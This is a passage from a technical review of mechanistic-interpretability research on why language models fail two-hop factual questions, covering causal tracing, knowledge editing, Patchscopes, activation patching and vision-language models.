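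Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any given fact equally well. If this account were complete, the late layers would mostly move facts between token positions, which is close to what the missing-knowledge hypothesis requires.

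Researchers have since found similar patterns in newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports reproducing the earlier findings on Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model, and uses the results to choose layers 3 to 10 for editing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applies tracing to Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and finds that the locations barely changed.

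But individual facts vary a lot around these averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts one by one in the 28-layer GPT-J. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene, and for some it peaked as late as layers 16 to 20.

Causal tracing also locates information in hidden states, not in weights. A state restored after layer 15 must still pass through the 33 layers above before the model again predicts "Seattle". The method shows that the state contains enough information for those layers to produce the answer, but it can't rule out that they add knowledge of their own.

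### How the model reads a fact out

Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J carry facts from the subject to the end of a sentence. They found that the models first add related information to their representation of the subject. To measure this, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off the early MLPs, ten layers at a time, cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

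Information about the relation then reaches the last token. Blocking attention from the last token to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Attention to these words mattered in earlier layers than attention to the subject did.

Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. For 68% of the questions put to GPT-2, at least one attention update to the last token scored the model's answer highest, compared with 31% for MLP updates. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention wasn't simply copying a word that already stood out.

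Some of the knowledge needed for this step lies in the attention weights. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own parameters. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters linked the subject directly to the answer. In GPT-2, there were about 150 such heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. This analysis is approximate, because it applies the heads to the raw vectors for words instead of the enriched states the heads normally receive. Still, it is evidence that the upper layers do more than copy. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in GPT-J and the 2025 model Qwen3 8B, likewise concludes that both attention and MLP layers store knowledge.

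The upper heads depend on the earlier enrichment, though. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Liu and colleagues describe a similar process for multi-hop questions in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, in which shallow MLPs recall information broadly and deeper attention layers then extract it selectively.

In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the early MLPs can start adding facts about Lennon as soon as the model processes his name. They might add the Beatles, Liverpool and Yoko Ono to the state at "Lennon", and the upper layers would then extract Ono from that state. In the two-hop question, only the layers that remain after the model has identified Lennon can add facts about him.

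### Two parts of one fact

Yu and colleagues located these steps more precisely in Llama 2 7B. They used prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" and analysed 889 cases in which the model answered both single-hop questions and the two-hop question correctly.

Their method, logit flow, scores individual neurons. For a neuron in a deep layer, the score is how much its output $v$ raises the log probability of the answer $s$ when added to the state $h$ that enters the layer:

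$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Neurons in shallow layers rarely raise the answer's probability directly, but they can activate deeper neurons that do. The researchers therefore scored shallow MLP neurons by how strongly they activated the 300 most important attention neurons.

They distinguish four stages. At "Mozart", MLP neurons enrich the entity and attention neurons then extract its attributes. At "mother" and "is", MLP neurons enrich the state again, and attention and MLP neurons together produce "Maria". The first two stages turn an entity into features, and the last two combine those features with a relation to get the answer. For a second hop, this gives

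$$e_2 \rightarrow \text{features of } e_2 \quad \text{(layers 7 to 20)}$$

$$\text{features of } e_2 + r_2 \rightarrow e_3 \quad \text{(layers 20 to 31)}$$

where the layers run from 0 to 31.

Word order helps to explain this split. When the model processes "Mozart's", it hasn't yet reached "mother" or "father", so its state there is the same for both questions. That state can hold features pointing to both parents, Maria and Leopold, but it can't favour the right one. Yu and colleagues checked this by comparing the two names' scores. The state at "Mozart" didn't separate them, but a gap appeared at later tokens, after the model had extracted Mozart's attributes.

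If the same division holds for Lennon, the late layers contain part of the fact about his wife. They can turn Lennon's features and "spouse" into Yoko Ono, but they can't easily supply the features. If the representation of Lennon at "is" in layer 24 contains little more than his name, the layers that could have added his features have already run, and the later layers lack the features they need. If the representation already includes those features, the later layers may be able to finish the second hop.

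This makes the deadline later than the simple version of the hypothesis suggests. In Biran and colleagues' failed runs on the same model, when Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2, the entity first appeared around layer 16 on average. That layer is inside the band where Yu and colleagues place enrichment, and before the later band begins. A few layers may not be enough to enrich the entity, but this average doesn't suggest that a typical failure misses the deadline. Yu and colleagues find that information about the bridge arrives as late as layer 28 in some failures, though they put more weight on competition from the bridge entity itself.

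There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact layers. First, logit flow identifies neurons that push the output towards the answer, and these tend to lie near the output even if some of them only amplify an answer the model has already computed. Second, the prompts name the entity before the relation, while Biran and colleagues' questions name the relations first. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the state at "Lennon" can already contain information about "spouse", so the model may be able to combine the entity and the relation in lower layers.

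### Does a two-hop question use the same copy of a fact?

If a model stored each fact once, changing that stored fact should change every answer that depends on it. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-J, using methods that rewrite a fact by changing the model's weights. In one example, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model then names Hartford as the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

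The researchers used PMET, an existing method for editing a model's facts, on layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and sorted two-hop questions by whether the edited fact came first or second. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the edited model gave the right new answer 43% of the time when the edit affected the first hop and 5% when it affected the second. On ordinary questions, the figures were 64% and 3%. The second-hop questions weren't much harder to begin with, since GPT-J had correctly answered 20% and 19% of the two fill-in-the-blank sets before the edits.

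Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that a model looks up the first hop in shallow layers, as it does for a single-hop question, but the second hop in deeper layers that the edit did not change. In GPT-J, the bridge entity was most visible at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity from the last token's state in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while removing an irrelevant word had no significant effect. So, at least for questions that GPT-J can answer, the bridge entity helps produce the answer well past the middle of the network.

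They therefore added a second edit, which used a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and changed layers 16 to 20. The table shows the results of leaving out parts of the procedure. Its last column shows how often the edited model passed a test on the single fact.

| Edits to GPT-J | Multi-hop questions answered with the new fact | Single-fact test passed |
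|---|---|---|
| Shallow layers with a single-hop prompt (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Shallow layers with a single-hop prompt, then deep layers with a two-hop prompt | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deep layers with a two-hop prompt only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| Shallow layers, then deep layers, both with a single-hop prompt | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| Shallow layers with a single-hop prompt, then shallow layers with a two-hop prompt | 15.1% | 99.6% |

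Editing deeper layers helped only slightly unless the researchers also used a two-hop prompt. The second edit in the full method targets the last token of the prompt, while the first targets the last token of the subject, so we can't attribute the improvement to depth alone. The two-hop prompts also resemble the test questions more closely than a plain statement about Spain does.

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-J has a shallow copy of "Madrid" for single-hop questions and a deep copy for two-hop ones. But a shallow edit could also fail with only one copy, for a reason that lies in how these edits work. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced, treats a matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ comes from the state at the subject's last token, here "Spain", and the new value $v_*$ leads the model to say "Hartford". The method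 changes the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}$$

where $C$ reflects how keys vary in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is a vector that makes $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k$. This is near zero if $k$ has little in common with $k_*$ by this measure.

PMET calculates its changes in a similar way. If the model represents Spain differently when it infers the country from Picasso's citizenship, the edited layers may still return Madrid. The model may also identify Spain only after layer 8, when the edited layers have already run.

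The deep-only edit is another reason to doubt that the model stores two separate copies of a fact. The edit used two-hop prompts, yet the model still passed the single-fact test in 67% of cases, so single-hop questions seem to depend on some of the same deep layers. That fits the division Yu and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B, where both kinds of question need the late step that turns features and a relation into an answer.

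### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Hase and colleagues raise a more general problem for this kind of evidence. They tested whether editing a fact works better in the layers where causal tracing locates it. For each of 652 facts, they used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers of GPT-J, then measured how much the edit raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

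The location that tracing found for a fact made almost no difference to edit success. In most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The weak link between tracing results and editing success held when the researchers used other measures of success, fine-tuned the weights instead of using ROME, or tried to erase or strengthen the true fact. These checks matter because ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Even in the most favourable case, which used the same noisy input as causal tracing, the tracing results explained only about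 3% more of the variation. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) also reports accurate edits across many layers and in both attention and MLPs.

Hase and colleagues think that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. They also think that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. They accept causal tracing as a way to find where hidden states carry information, but argue that this is a different question from the one editing answers.

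This weakens one half of the argument from Zhang and colleagues. The success of an edit to layers 16 to 20 doesn't show that GPT-J originally stored the fact there. The failure of the shallow edits is more informative, because it shows that some computation in the two-hop run still produced "Madrid" without using the changed association, although it doesn't show which layer was responsible.

### Backup routes in newer models

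Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) reply to Hase and colleagues in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They took 2,000 facts that each model completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and froze the state at the entity after a given layer, so all later layers received the same state. If the model still output "German", the entity needed no further processing after that layer.

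On average, this point came after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though for some facts it came at layer 15 or even 20. The early averages agree with the older results about enrichment. The later layers at the end of the sentence still have to read the fact out, so the model hasn't finished recalling it by layer 5 or 8.

Hochman and colleagues then looked for the layers that the entity's state has to pass through. They let a chosen set of layers process Merkel. For the layers in between, they substituted the state of someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. A single layer was usually not enough. The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors as a layer.

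Continuing the search into deeper layers revealed a second set of routes, which worked as backups for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These backup routes ended on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. In a version of the experiment without the misleading states, they ended around layers 18 and 21.

Middle layers can therefore often do work that the model normally finishes much earlier. This counts against a strict version of the premise, in which a model can't enrich an entity once the early layers have run. However, the researchers don't know whether models ever use the backup routes in an ordinary run. The routes also start from the entity's own name, which a two-hop question doesn't provide.

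Another of their tests more closely resembles a bridge entity arriving late. They gave Merkel's finished state only to the layers above the point where it was complete, and gave all the layers below the other person's state. Llama failed to give the right answer in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%. When they used the finished states from the deeper backup routes, which became available later, both models failed in 77% of cases.

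So a complete representation of an entity can come too late for the model to use it, even though the model has the fact. But the comparison with an ordinary two-hop question is imperfect, because the end of the sentence could already have picked up information about the wrong person, which may have pushed the model towards the wrong language. In an ordinary two-hop question, the earlier layers have no bridge entity to read at that point, right or wrong.

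Hochman and colleagues suggest that because recalling a fact takes several transformations, an edit can succeed at any necessary stage, regardless of where the fact is stored. This would explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they didn't test the idea by editing the models.

### What the late layers lack

These results only partly support the premise that late layers lack the facts. Late layers often contain the step from an entity's features and a relation to the answer, but they seem much less suited to the earlier step of building those features from the entity. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this. Simple predictors trained on hidden states could read facts such as atomic numbers from the intermediate layers, while later layers seemed to be more involved in putting them into words. This is evidence that the facts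 can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses them to produce its answers.

The order of the two steps is fairly well established. Researchers have found it with different methods in models from 2019 to 2025, although most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It is much less certain that late layers lack the first step. Most of these experiments show where a model normally enriches an entity, and few test what later layers could do with an entity that has not been enriched. Hochman and colleagues' backup routes suggest that middle layers can often compensate for early ones, but the last quarter of the network remains largely untested.

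The missing-knowledge hypothesis therefore explains a failure only if the representation of Lennon reaches "is" without the features that would lead to Yoko Ono, and too late for the remaining layers to add them.

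## Does the bridge entity reach the end of the question in time and strongly enough?

The late layers may be able to retrieve the name of Lennon's wife but never receive a usable representation of Lennon. That representation might not reach "is", or it might be too weak to trigger the second lookup. In "CaKE", Yao and colleagues looked for both problems and found two groups of failures that look quite different inside the model. Only one group fits the explanation that the bridge entity arrives late, and even in that group Patchscopes usually fails to find the entity at "is" in any layer.

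### Does the same second hop ever work?

Yao and colleagues used questions from the "Hopping Too Late" dataset for which Llama 3 8B Instruct or Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, both from 2024, could recall each fact on its own. They then sorted the questions the model got wrong by whether it could complete the same second hop in another question.

Yao and colleagues call a model's failure on the *Imagine* question "inconsistent" if the model correctly completes "The spouse of the author of In His Own Write is", because that question has the same bridge entity, Lennon, and the same second relation. They call the failure "incorrect" if the model never identifies Lennon's wife when the question leaves him unnamed, whichever of his works it mentions. They analysed 1,005 successes, 1,032 inconsistent failures and 1,240 incorrect failures for Llama, and 241, 252 and 275 for Qwen.

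If a model answers the book question correctly, it can find Lennon's wife during a two-hop run. A missing fact is then unlikely to explain why it fails the *Imagine* question, unless Lennon appeared later in the *Imagine* run. But if the late layers do lack the fact, we would expect the model to fail on most or all routes to it, so the incorrect group is the natural place to look for missing facts.

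This division is rough. The success on the book question could come from a shortcut that the filters missed. A second hop that occurs in only one or two questions also has few chances to succeed, so some failures may count as incorrect only because the dataset has no easier route to the same bridge.

### What reaches the end of the question

Yao and colleagues ran Patchscopes at t1 ("Imagine") and t2 ("is"). Each table cell gives the share of questions in which they found the item, followed by the first layer where they found it, on average.

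| Model | Item | Successes | Inconsistent failures | Incorrect failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (32 layers) | Bridge at t1 | 63.1%, layer 6.3 | 75.2%, layer 6.0 | 48.7%, layer 8.2 |
| | Bridge at t2 | 67.8%, layer 13.2 | 59.8%, layer 9.8 | 17.7%, layer 21.1 |
| | Second relation at t2 | 66.9%, layer 14.0 | 49.0%, layer 13.8 | 28.1%, layer 13.7 |
| | Target at t2 | 56.5%, layer 18.8 | 22.7%, layer 20.7 | 18.3%, layer 18.0 |
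| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (28 layers) | Bridge at t1 | 71.2%, layer 4.3 | 74.1%, layer 4.7 | 46.7%, layer 5.1 |
| | Bridge at t2 | 52.9%, layer 7.9 | 63.7%, layer 9.5 | 18.9%, layer 13.5 |
| | Second relation at t2 | 75.8%, layer 8.1 | 75.2%, layer 10.4 | 44.8%, layer 9.7 |
| | Target at t2 | 71.2%, layer 16.4 | 39.4%, layer 17.4 | 25.2%, layer 11.4 |

In Llama's inconsistent failures, the bridge entity appears at t2 almost as often as in successes, and more than three layers earlier on average. Late arrival therefore can't explain this group as a whole, although the bridge entity may still arrive late in individual runs. The target appears less than half as often as in successes, so the second hop seems to fail even though the bridge entity has arrived.

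Qwen's results are less clear. The bridge entity appears at t2 more often in inconsistent failures than in successes, but 1.6 layers later, at layer 9.5 of 28. That still leaves about two thirds of the network for the second hop, so I doubt such a small delay explains most of the failures, though it could contribute to them.

The incorrect group fits "hopping too late" much better. When Patchscopes finds the bridge at t2 in Llama, it first finds it at layer 21.1 on average, about eight layers later than in successes. But this average comes from only about 220 of the 1,240 questions, or roughly a tenth of all Llama's failures in the study. In the other 1,020 or so, Patchscopes doesn't find the bridge at t2 in any layer. The first hop also seems less reliable in this group, since the bridge is less often visible at t1.

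These two groups could explain why Biran and colleagues found so little delay in Llama 3 8B. If we combine Llama's failures, weighting each group by the number of questions where Patchscopes found the bridge at t2, the average first layer is about 12.8. This is slightly earlier than the 13.2 for successes because the early arrivals offset the late ones. In Qwen, the combined average is about 10.5, compared with 7.9 for successes, so the bridge still appears later in failures overall.

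The second relation often seems to be missing too, although Yao and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the bridge entity. In their results for Llama, Patchscopes detects the relation at t2 in 67% of successes but only 28% of incorrect failures. If the late layers receive Lennon without the information that the question is about his spouse, they can't look her up.

### Can the late layers use an entity that does arrive?

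To test whether the model uses the bridge entity it represents at t2, Yao and colleagues replaced that entity with another. For example, they took a question about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and replaced the representation of France with one of China. If the later layers perform the second hop, the answer should change to "Renminbi". These swaps worked in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. Replacing the relation, such as "official currency" with "capital", worked in 56% of cases in Llama and 55% in Qwen.

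These results suggest that the layers above the swap can often complete a second hop once they have a clear representation of the entity. But a hidden state taken from a run about China could already contain the answer, the renminbi, and then the model would only have to copy it. The success rates in "CaKE" don't distinguish retrieval through the bridge entity from copying. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) uses patching experiments designed to distinguish them in looped language models, which pass their hidden states through the same layers several times.

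The right entity can also arrive in a form that the second hop can't use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes this problem in transformers trained on a simple two-hop task. The researchers took the state that the first hop produced and inserted it into the second-hop question in place of the bridge entity's name. The models failed completely on kinds of questions outside the training data. The paper attributes this to the models never having learned from the task to treat the bridge entity as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. It also describes this ability as trivial for well-trained language models, so the result is more a warning about patching than a likely explanation for failures in Llama.

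### Do the repairs identify the cause?

Yao and colleagues tried to repair the failures by back-patching at t1, by back-patching at t2, and by copying a state from t1 to t2. The copy is meant to carry Lennon from "Imagine" to "is", which attention failed to do. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier tried a similar repair, moving the result of the first hop to the position of the second hop's subject. *Auto-Patching* (2025) extends their method with classifiers that choose which of Llama 2's hidden states to patch.

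Back-patching worked better on the inconsistent failures, while copying from t1 to t2 usually worked better on the incorrect ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistent failures come from a "weak signal", which back-patching amplifies, and that the incorrect ones come from a "propagation failure", in which the bridge entity doesn't reach t2.

The difference between the groups is better evidence than the high success rates. Luck or extra computation might explain why either repair works, but wouldn't readily explain why the better repair depends on the group. The incorrect failures are the group where the bridge is usually undetectable at t2, so it makes sense that copying it there helps them more.

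I think "failed transfer" is a reasonable description of many failures, but the experiment doesn't show that the missing bridge alone causes them. "Imagine" comes after "spouse" in the question, so its state can carry both the relation and Lennon. It may also carry the answer, since Liu and colleagues could often decode the answer at the end of the source entity's name. Copying that state may therefore have supplied any of the three.

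There is less evidence for a "weak signal", because Patchscopes records only whether it finds an entity, and Yao and colleagues did not measure the bridge's strength in the failed runs. Their closest evidence is an example in which they edited models to make Eddie Mathews, an American baseball player, a citizen of the United Kingdom, then asked for the capital of his country. A model trained to use the new fact in multi-step tasks answered "London", and it gave the bridge entity a much higher score at t2 than models edited by two other methods, which answered incorrectly. This fits the weak-signal explanation, but the training could also have changed many other things.

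Liu and colleagues instead attribute the failures to weak recall of the later facts and weak extraction of the answer. In failed runs of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, they found too little information about the later entities in the shallow layers at t2. In the deeper layers, the target was often no easier to decode than the bridge. Their explanation overlaps with the earlier one, because a weak representation of Lennon could itself make the model recall Ono weakly.

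The repairs also don't show that the late layers hold the second fact. As with back-patching, earlier layers may have supplied that fact, unless the copy entered at a late layer.

### Earlier attempts to supply the entity

Researchers were already trying to supply the bridge entity before "Hopping Too Late" appeared. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, inserted its name directly into GPT-2, a model from 2019. One of their prompts was "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", for which the bridge is the Great Barrier Reef. They turned the tokens of that name into a vector and added it to the output of attention in one layer:

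$$a^{\ell} \rightarrow a^{\ell} + \tau B W_U^{\top}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds in layer $\ell$, $B$ marks the tokens in the name, $W_U$ is the matrix that normally converts a state into token scores, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the injection. In this example, the probability of "Australia" rose by 189%.

They tested 106 handwritten pairs of questions and 1,000 that a program generated from templates. In each pair, one question named the bridge entity and the other only described it. The table shows the average probability of the right answer before the injection and the average relative gain in that probability with the best injection layer and strength.

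| Model and questions | Best layer | Bridge described | Bridge named | Gain from injecting the bridge | Change from injecting random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 7 of 12 | 8.7% | 15.7% | +45% | −8% to −6% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 6 of 12 | 0.086% | 0.07% | +424% | −17% to +2% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 14 of 36 | 15.7% | 28% | +68% | −10% to −4% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 8 of 36 | 0.2% | 0.23% | +204% | +4% to +18% |

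The 424% gain is the least convincing result here. GPT-2 Small gave the right answer a probability below 0.1% even when the question named the bridge entity, so it mostly lacked the second fact.

The handwritten questions are better evidence. For those, naming the bridge nearly doubled the probability of the right answer, injecting it gave a smaller gain, and random words made the right answer less likely. But injection worked best near the middle of GPT-2 Small and in the first half of GPT-2 Large, so these results show that supplying the bridge can help, but not that late layers can use it.

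Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, repeated the injections in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The probability of the right answer rose by 221% on average, but the same answer also became far more likely on unrelated questions, where its probability had been 0.3%. An injected name may therefore make words associated with it more likely whether or not they answer the question.

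Li and colleagues also examined how models get two-hop questions wrong. In a sample of 200, Llama 2 7B stopped at the bridge entity in 36% of cases. In 15% it gave the right kind of answer but seemed to have lost the bridge entity, and in 14% it gave a near miss, such as Los Angeles for the capital of the United States. In 12% it seemed to skip the bridge entity.

They used the logit lens on one example of each error. The bridge never emerged in the example where the model had lost it, and emerged only in the last layer in the near miss. In the other two examples, it was weaker than in the matching single-hop question. Yao and colleagues later described the same problems, but one example of each can't show how common they are. The percentages are for types of wrong answer, not for how often the bridge was absent, weak or late. In the run where the model answers "France", the bridge, France,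 may have been strong enough to beat the right answer, so it is odd to call it too weak.

To repair these errors, Li and colleagues ran the second-hop question on its own, with the bridge entity named, and copied activations from that run into the failed two-hop run. Copying the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 of 32 helped most. Their method, CREME, changes the attention weights so that the two-hop question produces this output without any copying. In Llama 2 7B, the share of questions on which the right answer scored above the original wrong one rose from 59.5% to 87.5%. For reworded questions, it rose from 35.7% to 52.9%.

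By layer 18, however, attention in the single-hop run may already have extracted the answer, so CREME could be inserting the answer along with the bridge. Li and colleagues' best evidence against this comes from questions with the same first hop but a different second one. After an edit based on the nationality of the person who created the fictional French detective C. Auguste Dupin, the model also changed its answer about where the creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. The creator is Edgar Allan Poe, so Baltimore is correct, and copying "United States" would not be enough to produce it. Across such questions, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 127%, compared with 1,700% on the questions used for editing. CREME therefore seems to deliver some information about the bridge, but much of its effect may be specific to the edited answer.

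### When the entity comes from a picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a natural way to test late arrival. If someone shows a model a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in, the model has to recognize the glacier before it can recall Argentina. The glacier is the bridge entity, and the input doesn't include its name.

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) reported that models answer less accurately when they see an entity than when they read its name, even if they can identify it. The paper suggests that recognizing the subject uses up part of the model's capacity. It also notes that a picture can reveal the answer. For example, a player's French national uniform can reveal which language he speaks.

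*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on questions about an entity in a picture, and compared the results with those for text versions that named the entity. For most of the models, the original language model on which developers had built the vision-language model answered the text version. The researchers kept only questions where the vision-language model could name the entity in the picture, and collected 1,000 of these per model. For 11 of the 14, results were worse with the picture than with the name.

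The table gives the accuracy of six models, first when they answered directly and then when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Vision-language model | Direct, entity named | Direct, entity pictured | With reasoning, entity named | With reasoning, entity pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
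| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

The LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to a language model such as Llama 2 (2023) or Llama 3.1 (2024), lost the most. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both from 2025, lost little or nothing. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured object from the hidden states after each layer. The classifiers did well from the start in Gemma and Qwen, but poorly in the LLaVA models until the middle-to-late layers. So the models with large losses recognized the object later.

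They then tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong and its original language model got right. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLPs at the entity's name into the same layers of the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, which supports the idea that an entity recognized late misses the enrichment these MLPs provide.

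The 35% is weaker evidence than it appears. Venhoff and colleagues chose where to insert the material by estimating which position would most favour the language model's answer, and in this test that answer was always correct. Inserting the same material at random positions repaired 16%. Position therefore matters, but they didn't test irrelevant material, so we don't know how many errors an arbitrary disturbance would have repaired.

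Back-patching repaired only 13%. If late recognition were the whole problem, moving the recognized entity back to the early layers should have helped much more. Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed set of layers for each model, whereas Biran and colleagues searched every pair for each question, so we can't compare the two repair rates directly. But the low figure also fits another explanation Venhoff and colleagues offer, that LLaVA represents images in a form its language model's early layers can't use.

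Written reasoning should remove a problem that comes only from timing, because the written name passes through every layer. Reasoning more than closed the gap in Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and halved it in LLaVA-1.5-13B. But the gap stayed at 18 points in LLaVA-MORE-8B and grew from 11 to 17 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B, partly because reasoning often made that model's responses less structured. Late recognition probably causes some of the LLaVA models' errors, but at least two of these models have another problem that writing out the reasoning doesn't fix.

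## Is the right answer outweighed by a wrong one?

Suppose John Lennon reaches "is" in time and the late layers find his wife. The model can still answer "John Lennon" if his final score is higher than hers. If Ono and Lennon have the scores $z_3$ and $z_2$, the model's probabilities for the two names have the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{Ono})}{p(\text{Lennon})} = e^{\,z_3 - z_2}$$

If a layer adds 1 to Ono's score and 3 to Lennon's, it has done part of the second hop but made Ono about seven times less likely relative to Lennon.

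In "Back Attention", Yu and colleagues argue that two-hop failures often happen because a wrong answer outweighs the right one. If they are right, the late layers hold at least part of the second fact and use it, but the bridge entity's score rises more than the correct answer's.

### Leopold, Maria and Constanze

Their main example is "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". Mozart's mother, Maria, was married to Leopold, so the right answer is "Leopold". A model will answer "Maria" if it stops after the first hop, or "Constanze" if it skips that hop and looks up Mozart's own spouse.

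Yu and colleagues began to suspect that wrong answers were competing with the right one when they applied logit flow, their neuron-scoring method, to two-hop questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly. Attention neurons at the relation words ("mother" and "spouse") mattered much less than in single-hop questions. Mozart's features seemed to pass mainly from his name to the end of the question, where they could support the wrong answers Maria and Constanze as well as the right one, Leopold.

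The researchers then took 568 questions in which the source, bridge and target are all people, and checked which of the three candidates the model ranked highest. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, ranked the right answer first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first hop in 5.3%. The bridge entity ranked first in about 89% of the cases where the right answer did not.

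These percentages add up to 100 because the comparison includes only three names. Even if another word ranked above all three, the question counts towards whichever name ranked highest among them. The 42.4% may therefore overstate how often the model would answer with the bridge entity if any word were allowed. Yu and colleagues don't report checking that the model had learned the second fact in all 568 cases, as they did for their 889 successes. In some cases where the bridge entity ranked highest, the model may not have learned the second fact, such as whom Maria married.

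The bridge entity is also a more likely wrong answer when both it and the right answer are people. "Spouse" calls for a person, and Maria, the bridge, is a person. When a question asks for a head of state and the bridge is a country, the model should be less likely to answer with the bridge.

It doesn't always do so. In one of the 200 failures that Li and colleagues examined, Llama 2 7B was asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, and it answered "France". In 36% of those 200 failures, the model answered with the bridge entity, even though it could give any answer. Small models from 2025 still make this mistake, as the Hamlet example showed.

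### How the bridge entity gets ahead

A transformer's states at a word don't depend on later words, so its states at "mother" are identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The high layers there therefore favour Maria equally in both. This is useful in the first sentence, where she is the answer, but in the second the answer is her husband.

According to Yu and colleagues, this state reaches the end of the question at about layer 28 in the failed runs, close to the top of the model. The few remaining layers can still combine Maria's features with "spouse", which raises Leopold's score. But the state from "mother" also raises Maria's score directly, and by more than Leopold's.

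To support this, the researchers compared questions the model answered correctly with those where it predicted the bridge entity. They used logit flow and activation patching to measure how much the position of the first relation ("mother") contributed. The table gives the shares they report for three models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Method | Right answer predicted | Bridge entity predicted |
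|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Activation patching | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logit flow | 6.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activation patching | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Logit flow | 17.5% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Activation patching | 11.2% | 21.5% |

The pattern is consistent, but the logit flow comparison may be partly circular. The method traces whatever the model finally predicts, which would be Leopold in the successes and Maria in the failures, so we should expect "mother" to matter more when we trace Maria. The comparison shows where Maria's support comes from, but not whether the model would have predicted Leopold without it. A direct test would remove the support Maria gets from "mother" and check whether Leopold moves into first place. Yu and colleagues report no such test.

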